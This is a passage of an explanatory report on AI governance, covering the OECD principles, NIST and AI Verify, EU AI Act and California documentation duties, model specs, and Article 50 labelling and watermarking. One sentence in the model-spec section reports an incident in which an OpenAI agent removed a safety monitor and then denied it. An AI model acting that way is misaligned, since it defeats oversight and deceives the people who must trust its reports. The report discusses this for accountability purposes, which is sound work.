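Most of the guidance consists of practical examples. For robustness, they include red teaming where the risk justifies it, watching for changes in the data, and tracking performance against "agreed metrics". For transparency, they include disclosures at several levels of detail for different readers, and records of the model's limitations and of whether the company has communicated them. These are sensible practices, but the examples include no pass mark. Companies are to set their own "risk-tolerance thresholds", and the guidance does not specify who must agree to the metrics. The OECD adds that the examples are not an exhaustive checklist and that some will not suit every situation.

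The lack of pass marks fits the purpose of the guidance. The OECD describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". Companies need not solve every problem at once, and their efforts should be proportionate to their size and to the severity of the harm. This is reasonable for a firm that runs hundreds of systems or has a staff of ten, but improvement does not show that a system is good enough. If the share of a lender's decisions that change because of typing errors falls from 9 percent to 6, the lender has improved, but about one applicant in seventeen still gets a different answer because of a typing error. The guidance partly makes up for this by recommending that companies set targets with deadlines and halt any system that is doing severe harm.

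OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that lobbied for a stronger text, welcomed the six steps and the emphasis on consulting the people affected. It was disappointed that the guidance does not list the many harms AI can do to people and the environment. It also objected that the text does not address governments as users and possible abusers of AI, and refers only indirectly to the gaps in other laws and standards.

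The complaint about harms is largely right. The guidance names credit scoring among the uses that other frameworks treat as high-risk, but it leaves each company to work out what could go wrong. The OECD defends this as a way to keep the text from going out of date. A list of harms would help a company choose properties and conditions, especially one that has never thought about people with irregular incomes. The company would still have to decide how much error is too much.

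### Outcomes, process checks and tests: NIST and AI Verify

Two older frameworks cover the same properties in more practical detail. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes results that an organisation should achieve. Singapore's AI Verify is closer to a form that a company fills in, with some software tests attached.

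NIST divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each contains categories and subcategories of actions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says are not a checklist. Robustness comes mainly under "measure". In the wording that myctrl.tools reproduces, an organisation should demonstrate that a system is "valid and reliable", measure its performance in conditions similar to actual use, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development. It should also show that the remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance. The lender could use its income test for this, but NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so the 2 percent would still be the lender's own figure.

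AI Verify lists outcomes for each of its 11 principles, processes for each outcome, and evidence for each process. For every process, the company marks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. The online version of the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 15 checks on transparency and ten on robustness, but only one on explainability.

Most of these are process checks, which establish that a company has done something. One transparency check, for example, calls for documents showing that the company told people which factors led to a decision. The lender could answer "yes" with a copy of its refusal letter, even if applicants didn't understand it. For another check, the *AI Verify Testing Framework* suggests using interviews or questionnaires to find out whether test users know that they are dealing with generative AI. This comes much closer to measuring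 understanding, and the lender could use the same method for its application page.

The robustness section begins with a test in which a company measures a model's accuracy, adds noise to the data and measures again. For a chatbot, it adds typing errors or synonyms to the questions. This test is far more specific than anything in Principle 1.4, but, as described above, accuracy can stay the same while individual decisions change. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the ready-made software toolkit for traditional models tests only fairness, explainability and robustness. For the framework's other principles, a company relies on documents and on tests it arranges itself.

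AI Verify does not supply the threshold either. For its repeatability check, a company runs a model several times and sees whether the outputs stay within limits that the system's owner accepts. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) says that the toolkit "verifies claimed performance". If the lender claims that at most 5 percent of its decisions will change and 3 percent do, a tester can confirm the claim but cannot tell the lender that 5 percent was too high a limit.

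AI Verify is the better starting point for the lender because it provides a test to run and a record to keep. NIST's text is more useful for a large organisation that has to decide how dozens of systems fit together. Using both need not double the work, because the AI Verify Foundation has published a comparison that lets companies use AI Verify to pursue NIST's outcomes as well. The lender should note which edition of NIST's text it used, because NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 December, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

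### Four implementation gaps

An implementation gap is a point where a principle leaves open something that a company or an authority needs to know. There are four kinds:

- **Meaning gap:** the principle does not settle what must be done. The lender cannot tell from Principle 1.3 whether a difference between 6 and 9 percent is a limitation that it should disclose.
- **Measure gap:** the duty is clear enough, but people can measure success in several ways that give different answers, such as 3 percent and 15 percent for the same test.
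- **Threshold gap:** everyone agrees on the measure, and nobody has fixed how good the result must be.
- **Enforcement gap:** nobody outside the company has the task of checking, or the power to act on a failure.

Texts that share the same headings often mean different things by them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared AI ethics guidelines from companies, research institutions and public bodies around the world. The guidelines converged on five principles, including transparency, but differed substantially on what the principles meant, whom they concerned and how to carry them out.

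Research can narrow gaps in measurement, and in 2025 NIST began drafting proposals for a standard on AI testing and evaluation. But some measurements will stay difficult. For example, to compare a credit model with the loan officers it replaces, the lender needs to know how often the officers were wrong. NIST points out that such human baselines are hard to establish because people and AI systems go about tasks differently.

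Closing a threshold gap requires a decision about who should bear which losses, which cannot be made through better testing. Companies also have a fair argument against setting a single number for everyone. *Implementing the OECD AI Principles* (Evgeniou and Boza, 2022), written for Business at OECD, a group that represents business, studied tools from seven companies. Meta had expected to use one method for every case in which it explains to Facebook users why they see a post or an advertisement, but had to develop a different method for each. The study advises regulators to allow different approaches. This is good advice about methods but a weaker argument against thresholds, since a regulator can set a limit for consumer credit without setting one for advertisements.

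The OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises partly address the enforcement gap. Anyone can bring a complaint about a multinational company to a National Contact Point, a state-based body that promotes the guidelines. According to the OECD, the contact point can offer conciliation, must issue a final statement and may make recommendations. But the procedure is consensual, so a refused applicant could obtain a critical statement and still not get the loan. A lender that operates in only one country may not count as a multinational.

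Closing one gap can leave the others open. In Australia, *Statement 27*, part of the government's rules for its own agencies, requires them to check that a system performs correctly according to "pre-defined metrics" and to test its explainability "as per the requirements". This duty is binding, but it depends on someone having already chosen the metrics and written the requirements. AI Verify, by contrast, provides a fairly specific test, but nobody is obliged to run it.

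### Can principles guarantee anything?

Ethicists argued about these gaps before most of the frameworks existed. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI with medicine, where four broad principles have guided ethics for decades. AI principles closely resemble the medical ones, so their supporters could hope for similar results. But Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

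AI development differs from medicine in four ways. First, doctors and patients share a basic aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Second, medicine has a long professional history in which scandals led to detailed norms, while AI developers come from many fields and have no common account of good practice. Third, medicine has ways to turn principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and licensing boards. Fourth, a negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, but most software engineers need no licence. Studies that Mittelstadt cites found that codes of ethics change behaviour only when organisations embed and enforce them.

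Words such as "fairness" have several reasonable meanings that conflict in practice, so governments can agree on the word while disagreeing about what it requires. Because nobody can deduce a specific requirement from a principle alone, each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification. For example, the lender cannot justify its 2 percent limit by citing the nearly 50 adherents that endorsed Principle 1.4, because none of them has endorsed that figure.

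The usual reply is that principles are meant only to give the people who write laws, standards and audits a shared starting point. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that principles are vague but proposes using them as a "North Star" for internal audits while formal standards are missing. *From What to How* (2019) calls the gap between principles and practice large but argues that designing AI together would be harder without a common framework.

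The OECD's record partly supports this reply. According to the OECD, the AI Act, NIST's framework, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide and the Council of Europe's convention all use the OECD's definition of an AI system or something close to it. That spares companies a lot of argument about which systems each text covers. The due diligence guidance also matches its first step to provisions in 18 other laws and frameworks, although the OECD cautions that the provisions are related but not equivalent.

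Agreement on substance is less secure. Disinformation was the main reason for the OECD's clause on information integrity. The United States adheres to the Recommendation containing that clause, yet NIST reports that in July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation from its framework. Governments and companies can keep endorsing the principle while applying it in opposite ways, which is the kind of hidden disagreement Mittelstadt warned about.

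Some of Mittelstadt's four reasons have weakened since 2019. Methods for translating principles into practice now exist, though most check procedures and leave the result to the company. In the EU, the AI Act will provide legal accountability for high-risk systems. Mittelstadt wrote that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data companies process. The AI Act partly meets that condition, but its duties are closer to those of a manufacturer, who must make a safe product, than to those of a doctor, who must put the patient first. And if principles succeed by leading to binding law, they have not succeeded alone, so Mittelstadt's main claim still holds.

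The argument about aims has weakened least, as the example of the invented lender shows. If an applicant overstates their income and gets a loan, the lender may lose the whole sum. If an applicant understates their income and is refused, the lender loses only some interest, but the applicant may be unable to repair the car they need for work. A lender that sets its own limits will probably be strict about the first error and relaxed about the second. Its single limit of 2 percent would hide this difference because it counts both errors together. Separate limits would reveal the difference, but Principle 1.4 does not require them.

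## Documenting the system for users, regulators and the public

The hypothetical lender now has test results, but nobody outside its risk department can use them until it writes them down. What it writes should depend on who will read it.

A business that uses an AI system needs to know how the system performed in tests, where it fails and what form the inputs must take, so that it can decide which cases to use the system for and when to overrule it. A regulator has to establish whether the provider obeyed the law, so it needs enough detail to repeat a test or trace a fault to its cause. Members of the public can rarely check technical claims themselves, but journalists, researchers and consumer groups can compare published claims with what customers experience. Publication also creates a dated record, so a company can't quietly change its claims after something goes wrong.

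### Instructions for use under Article 13

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers, who are its users, instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The lender would be writing the instructions for its scoring formula for its own loan officers. The duty matters more when a system is passed to another organisation, so in the example below the lender licenses its formula to a second invented lender. The left column follows the list in the European Commission's *Article 13*, and the entries on the right are invented.

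| Required content | What the invented lender could write |
|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Name and address of the lender, email of its credit-risk team |
| Intended purpose | Small consumer loans, not mortgages or business loans |
| Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | Income errors of up to 10 percent change 3 percent of all decisions, and 15 percent of those within 5 points of the pass mark |
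| Circumstances that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | The records may mix up two people with the same name |
| Features that help explain an output, "where applicable" | The points that each input added or removed |
| Performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" | The formula misjudges 6 percent of borrowers with steady incomes and 9 percent of those with irregular ones |
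| Specifications for input data, "when appropriate" | Monthly income in thousands of euros, never yearly income |
| Help with interpreting the output, "where applicable" | The pass mark is 60, and a score is not a probability of repayment |
| Changes planned at the first conformity assessment, if any | The penalty for a missed payment may move between 12 and 18 points |
| Human oversight measures | A loan officer reviews every score from 55 to 65 |
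| Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | Any office computer; new weights every year |
| How to collect and read the logs, "where relevant" | The software stores the inputs, score and formula version for each application |

The qualifiers matter most in the row on groups. A provider with a poor figure for people with irregular incomes could decide that publishing it is not "appropriate". But the duty to state known circumstances that affect accuracy has no such qualifier, so a provider that has measured the difference would probably have to disclose it. A provider that never measured it has less to disclose, which gives providers a reason not to measure.

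VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, calls Article 13 one of the most rigorous transparency frameworks in the world. That is a fair description of what Article 13 covers, but it lets the provider choose the metric, so the lender could report the 3 percent and omit the 15.

### What providers of general-purpose models must write

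Providers of general-purpose models write documentation for users, regulators and the public. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must keep a technical file on how they trained and tested the model, including the results of their evaluations, and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the file also covers the computing power, training time and energy that the model used. Businesses that build the model into their own products receive a separate, shorter set of documents. The public gets a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train the model.

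The AI Office supplies a template for that summary. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the first part identifies the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second lists the sources, including public and non-public datasets, material scraped from websites, data from users and synthetic data. The third covers how the provider respected limits on text and data mining and how it removed illegal content. A customer could use the summary to find out whether a provider trained its model on users' data, but not how well the model works.

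Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, do not have to write the first two documents unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption makes sense for a research group that can examine the weights itself, but a small lender can't learn much from the weights and would have to do without documents it could have read.

### California's disclosures

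California's SB 53 makes more of its required information public, but on a narrower subject. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before or when they release such a model, they must publish a transparency report that gives its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

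Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework describing how they manage such risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. These rules do not require developers to publish how often their models make ordinary errors, such as getting an interest rate wrong. CalMatters notes that a separate California law covers documentation of training data.

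The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. The enacted law only requires developers to disclose what use, if any, they make of outside evaluators.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

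A developer can put the California disclosures in a model card or system card, formats that predate the laws and that many developers already use. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) compares several documentation formats: datasheets and data statements describe datasets, model cards describe trained models, and FactSheets cover risk and compliance for a whole system. System cards, which the large AI companies publish with new models, usually combine test results with a description of the safeguards.

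For the invented lender, a datasheet would state which years the repayment records cover and that they include only people who received a loan. A model card would give the formula and its error rates. A system card would add the loan officer's review and the checks on the application form. If an applicant enters a yearly income in the monthly field, only the system card is likely to reveal the fault, because the formula itself works as the lender designed it to.

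According to *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, none of the older formats treats how a developer ran its tests as a separate subject for disclosure. This omission is serious because a reader who sees only the 3 percent figure can't tell which applicants the lender counted.

Documentation is also difficult to compare because developers use different names for the same things. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It found 947 different section names, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 labels.

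ISO/IEC (2025) tried to supply common terms in ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard that sorts information about AI systems into four levels:

- **Context:** effects on workers, consumers and the environment.
- **System:** intended and precluded uses, limitations, performance, and the organisation's own processes.
- **Model:** how the developer built it, and which other models it depends on.
- **Dataset:** where the data came from, how people prepared it, and its known biases.

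A shared list of fields makes missing information easier to notice. The lender's documents for the chatbot would need an entry for the model it depends on. The standard is a taxonomy meant to help organisations identify what information their readers need, but it doesn't set how much detail is enough. It is also a European standard, but the EU has not cited it under the AI Act, so using it brings no presumption of conformity.

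### Published statements of intended behaviour

Model cards describe what a developer built and measured. Some companies now also publish what they want their models to do. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults, which users and developers can change. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), published in January, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its general-access Claude models. Some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit the document.

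A published description of how a model is meant to behave helps people tell a fault from a deliberate choice. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, a developer's instructions normally take priority over a user's. Suppose a lender builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model and instructs it never to promise a loan. The lender could expect the chatbot to follow that instruction even when a customer asks for a promise, but it would not know how often the chatbot actually does so.

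OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why its models do not fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. Anthropic accepts that Claude may depart from its constitution, and promises to report this in places such as system cards.

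OpenAI has measured some of the difference. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used AI models to help write 596 test conversations for 225 clauses of the Spec. In one, a developer tells the model to answer every message with a single haiku, the user asks for three, and the model complies only if it writes one. An AI grader scored each response five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent.

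These figures are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to the risk in a particular use. The test has fewer than three conversations per clause, all simple text exchanges with no attempt to trick the model. The scores are also unweighted, so writing an extra haiku counts as much as giving dangerous advice. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and also scored highest, so it may have favoured its own style of answer. The results date from March. OpenAI changed the Spec in August, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), and again in October, so anyone who cites a compliance rate should give the version of the Spec as well as the model.

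Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, proposes that system cards give a test result for every behaviour in a spec, or explain why there is none. The system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discusses avoiding destructive actions on data, for example, but Chan found no clear test of whether the model pauses for approval when it should. Chan also wants companies to publish results from actual use and to compile serious violations. Incidents can reveal problems that a small test misses. Constantin reported one that OpenAI disclosed a week before the October revision, in which one of the company's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

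Chan acknowledges that a company that has to publish its compliance rate may write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones. Vagueness is already a problem if *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is right that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. A published spec is also unlikely to include an objective that the company would be ashamed of. Even so, a precise rule with an 85 percent compliance rate is more informative than a rule too vague for any test to show that a model broke it.

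### What the invented lender can learn about its chatbot's model

The lender's supplier must give it the documents listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. They must cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. They must also cover the tools needed to build the model into a product, and the type and origin of the training data. The lender can't use the number of parameters, and it may never learn how often the model's output contains made-up facts, because the list doesn't include test results.

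A broader duty in Article 53 could help the lender, because it requires the documents to give the lender a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. The lender could argue that nobody understands a chatbot's limitations without error rates. The supplier could answer that the same sentence of Article 53 protects its trade secrets. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) concludes that the EU's Code of Practice for these suppliers does not resolve the problem, because it largely repeats the limited list in the annex.

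The Act's main remedy is a written agreement between the two companies, but Article 25(4) requires this only for high-risk systems, and the lender's chatbot isn't one. The lender can still ask for better contract terms, though a small customer has little bargaining power.

The lender can also run its own tests on the chatbot. Suppose it asks 300 questions about its loans and gets 12 wrong answers, an error rate of 4 percent. This is better evidence for the lender's purposes than the supplier's general scores. But it applies only to the version tested, and Annex XII doesn't include advance notice of changes to the model. The lender also can't tell whether old loan terms in the training data caused the wrong answers, so it can't predict which questions the chatbot will get wrong next. Its documentation should separate what it tested from what it copied from the supplier's documents.

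The lender could add its own short behaviour statement. Chan suggests that statements from downstream companies may be more useful than the developer's, because a developer is unlikely to write rules for one industry. For example, a rule that the chatbot never predicts whether an application will succeed is easy for customers to understand and for the lender to test.

### How complete and accurate the documents are

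Many published documents omit information that a business in the lender's position would look for. *AI Transparency Atlas* used AI models to score the documentation of 50 models for completeness. Most providers scored below 60 percent, although a few leading laboratories reached 80 percent. Providers lost the most points for information on deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety. The researchers chose the weights themselves and gave 45 percent to two safety categories, so the ranking of gaps partly reflects what they considered important.

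*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated a bill of materials, a structured list of components, for each of the Hugging Face models it studied. There were major gaps in the information on datasets, limitations, safety and environmental effects. Coverage of limitations was better for models that linked to a paper and declared their datasets. When developers do address ethics, they write about some of these subjects. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes an analysis of 256 model cards in which the most common ethical themes were risky behaviour, intended uses and ways to reduce risk.

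A developer may have published information that is missing from its model card. *ES-Trace* (2026) audited 26 model cards for models that write code, and none contained the field for carbon emissions. The technical papers contained more on environmental effects. A fair audit therefore has to check the documents that a card links to, but a small company choosing a model may only have time to read the card.

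These studies measure whether information is present, but a complete card can still be false. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that developers could understate the risks of models they use internally if nobody outside can check. It predicts that they will have little incentive to do so, because their published frameworks and reports leave a written record that regulators can later use against them. This argument is less persuasive for a model that no outsider uses than for one whose faults customers will eventually notice.

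Some developers have a stronger reason not to disclose their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a company may prefer to break a disclosure rule if complying would expose it to heavier penalties under copyright or privacy law. For example, a developer that trained on books without permission would provide evidence against itself by disclosing them. Small fines for missing summaries are unlikely to persuade such a developer to comply.

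*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also warns of "safetywashing", in which a company discloses measures that look reassuring but do little for safety. It recommends that a model's card, use policy and licence agree with one another, which would make selective disclosure harder to sustain, and that third parties audit the claims. The audits matter more because, although consistency is easy to check, a company's documents can agree with one another and still be wrong.

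### Trade secrets, security and tiered access

Companies have two legitimate reasons to withhold information. Competitors could copy their methods, and attackers could exploit the details. Chan's example is a list of monitoring metrics, which could help someone evade a safety filter.

The invented lender faces a small version of the same problem. If it published its formula and pass mark, an applicant with one missed payment and a monthly income of €2,000 could work out that the loan requires €2,500 and claim to earn that much. But learning that the formula misjudges 9 percent of people with irregular incomes would not help anyone cheat. The objection is much stronger against publishing methods and thresholds than against publishing results, and users mostly need the results. The distinction is less clear for the most capable models, because a detailed test report may describe a vulnerability.

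Tiered access means giving different readers different amounts of detail. In the EU, developers give regulators the full technical file, which regulators must keep confidential, and publish a summary of the training content. California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

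Independent evaluators can form another tier. For its Frontier Risk Report, the evaluation group METR saw non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and did not need their approval to publish, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). But METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission. California's rule is better on this point because it lets readers know where something is missing, so they can at least ask about it.

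*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, and guarantees that developers cannot block the findings. Developers might be more willing to take part if they could withdraw before publication, but then the public would mainly see favourable reports. It is better to let a developer remove dangerous details from a report than to let it cancel the report.

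Tiered access addresses most of the arguments for secrecy, as long as someone reads the confidential tier. The EU's technical file goes to authorities only on request, so it protects nobody unless an official asks for it. The current tiers also give too little information to businesses like the hypothetical lender, which is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers but is not guaranteed the test results that the regulator can obtain. The supplier could share the model's error rates under a confidentiality agreement without revealing how it trained the model, and legislators could add those rates to the information that Annex XII requires.

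## Telling people that AI is involved

Documentation helps people who look for it, but a customer who opens the invented lender's chatbot will have read none of it and may not realise that no person is replying. Clause ii of Principle 1.3 calls for making people aware when they are interacting with AI, and clause c of Principle 1.4 calls for mechanisms that bolster information integrity. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act turns parts of both into law by requiring visible notices and machine-readable marks.

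Companies that prepared for Article 50 in early 2026 worked from drafts, but final texts have since replaced them. The voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling came out on 10 June. The Commission judged it adequate in July, and the European AI Board endorsed that assessment the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) followed on 20 July and replaced the May consultation draft, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Formal adoption had to wait for translations, which are now on the Commission's website.

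Neither text is binding, but the code has some effect even on companies that don't sign it. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed by the end of July (European Commission, 2026). Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. They expect other companies to compare their own measures with the code and explain why theirs are good enough.

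### The duties in Article 50

| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1): tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | The fact is obvious; the law authorises the system for criminal investigations, unless the public uses it to report crimes |
| 50(2): mark generated or altered audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input; authorised criminal investigations |
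| 50(3): tell people that a system is inferring their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | The law permits the system for criminal investigations |
| 50(4): label deepfakes | Deployer | Authorised criminal investigations; a lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| 50(4): label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Human review combined with editorial responsibility; authorised criminal investigations |

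The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so the invented lender could be fined at most €300,000 if its turnover were €10 million.

### Notice to people who are dealing with a machine

The invented lender is the provider of its chatbot, so it has to build the notice into the system. The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first exchange sufficient in most cases. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough on its own, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating somewhere that "Services on this website use AI". The chatbot must also say that it is an AI when a customer asks or seems likely to be confused.

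The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier contexts, such as financial advice and complaints handling. A chatbot that explains repayment dates probably isn't giving financial advice, but a customer who asks whether they can afford a loan is asking for it. The hypothetical lender would be wise to repeat the notice then.

The exception for obvious cases applies only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI, as with a coding tool that only professional developers can use. The Commission rules it out where the public has access and vulnerable people might not realise that AI is involved. Yet its examples of obvious cases include AI in home appliances, which children and elderly people also use. That example gives little support to a company that wants to rely on the exception for a product that can hold a conversation.

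Having a human in the process removes the duty to tell people about the AI only if the human does the communicating. If an employee of the example lender reads a reply that the AI drafted, corrects it and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee, so no notice is needed. The lender must still give notice if the chatbot replies by itself, even if an employee could in theory step in.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, are harder to cover with disclosure rules because their providers can't always predict whom they will contact. The Commission wants such agents to disclose that they are AI wherever they are reasonably likely to interact with a person, and to state on whose behalf they act. Article 50(1) only requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, so the duty to say whom the agent acts for has a weaker legal basis.

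Article 50(1) doesn't cover the invented lender's scoring formula, because applicants don't interact with it. Article 26(11) separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when those systems make or assist decisions about them. This duty takes effect with the other high-risk rules in December 2027. The OECD's view that people should be told about AI in decisions as well as in conversations will therefore become EU law in two stages.

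Article 50(3) would apply to the lender if it used software that inferred callers' stress from their voices. The lender would have to tell every caller about the software, including those whose recordings it analysed later. Article 50 doesn't require the lender to explain why it infers callers' stress, but data protection law does.

### Labels on deepfakes and published text

The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, but a video of a realistic, invented customer praising the lender's loans probably is. This reading stretches the word but fits the rule's purpose, because an invented customer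 can mislead people as effectively as an imitation of a real one.

Text needs a label only if a deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Suppose a lender posts an AI-written article on how rising interest rates affect household debt. The lender can leave out the label if someone who knows the subject reviews the substance, including the facts, and the lender takes editorial responsibility for the article. A spelling check is not enough. If staff later use AI to rewrite the approved article, the exception no longer applies.

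Two groups that matter for disinformation have no labelling duty. People who make deepfakes for purely personal, non-professional reasons do not have to label them, even if they post them on social media. Platforms that just pass on other people's content are not deployers either, and the Commission only encourages them to preserve marks. The largest platforms do have to reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent marking as one possible measure. Otherwise, a viewer of a privately made deepfake depends on the invisible mark that the provider should have added.

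### How marking works

The article requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. No single technique currently meets all four conditions, so the code generally calls for two layers of marking.

The first layer is signed metadata, a record inside the file. The provider's software writes that AI made or altered the content, adds the time where it can, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether somebody has changed the record. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that only C2PA, an existing standard for recording where content comes from, fits the code's description. The signature can't reveal that a record is missing, and a screenshot of the content doesn't include the record.

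The second layer is an invisible watermark. In a picture, the software slightly changes many pixels in a pattern that a detector can find. Because the pattern is spread across the picture, part of it can survive when compression discards fine detail or somebody crops the edges.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a watermark has to influence the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes one method. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a simplified version of the method, a secret key determines which half of all possible tokens are favoured, and the model becomes more likely to choose those tokens when several would fit. A detector with the key then counts the favoured tokens to check for the watermark.

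Suppose a watermarked text has 200 tokens and 140 of them, or 70 percent, are on the list. Ordinary text of that length would contain about 100 and practically never reach 140. If somebody paraphrases half of the tokens without knowing the list, the count falls to about 120, which roughly one in 350 ordinary texts would reach. A complete paraphrase brings the count down to about 100, so the watermark can no longer be detected.

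Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts, even if nobody edits them. A watermarked reply of 20 tokens would contain about 14 favoured ones, but about one in 17 unwatermarked texts of that length contains at least that many by chance.

The code allows for this by accepting a single layer of marking for free-form text, which can't carry metadata, and by letting providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether texts under 200 tokens need a watermark. Freshfields reads the code as not requiring one, while Gleiss Lutz thinks one is still necessary but can be less reliable. Many of the invented lender's chatbot replies would be that short. The Commission's own exclusion covers only much shorter outputs, such as single words and captions, so the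 lender should ask its supplier to watermark whatever it can.

Fingerprinting leaves the content unchanged. The provider computes a compact description of each output, stores it, and compares it with files that people submit later. Logging similarly keeps a record of the text a model wrote. Both can work after someone has removed every mark from the file, but the provider has to maintain a database, which for a chatbot could include private conversations. The code treats both as optional extras, and the law firm PLMJ notes that neither is enough by itself.

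How well each technique holds up depends on the product and on how heavily somebody edits the content, but the general pattern is as follows:

| Technique | Compression | Cropping or short extracts | Paraphrase | Removal of metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Only if the software preserves and updates the record | Only if the software preserves and updates the record | Does not apply to plain text | Lost |
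| Image watermark | Usually survives | Survives if enough of the picture remains | Does not apply | Survives |
| Text watermark | Survives | Weak in short extracts | Weakened or lost | Survives |
| Image fingerprint | Usually still matches | Less likely to match | Does not apply | Still matches |
| Text log | Still matches | Matches if the extract is long enough | Often fails to match | Still matches |

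The code also requires providers to keep existing metadata where technically feasible, prohibit users from removing marks, and offer a way to detect them, normally free of charge. The hypothetical lender may rely on its supplier's watermark, but must still be able to show that its own chatbot complies. If it uses a second tool to simplify the model's answers, the rewording may remove the watermark, so the lender should test the text that customers receive.

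### What a detector's flag is worth

Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 pictures, 100 of them AI-made, with a detector that catches 90 percent of AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It flags 90 AI-made pictures and 45 others, so one in three flags is false.

The result depends heavily on how common AI-made items are, even though the detector stays the same:

| Share of items that are AI-made | Share of flags that are false |
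|---|---|
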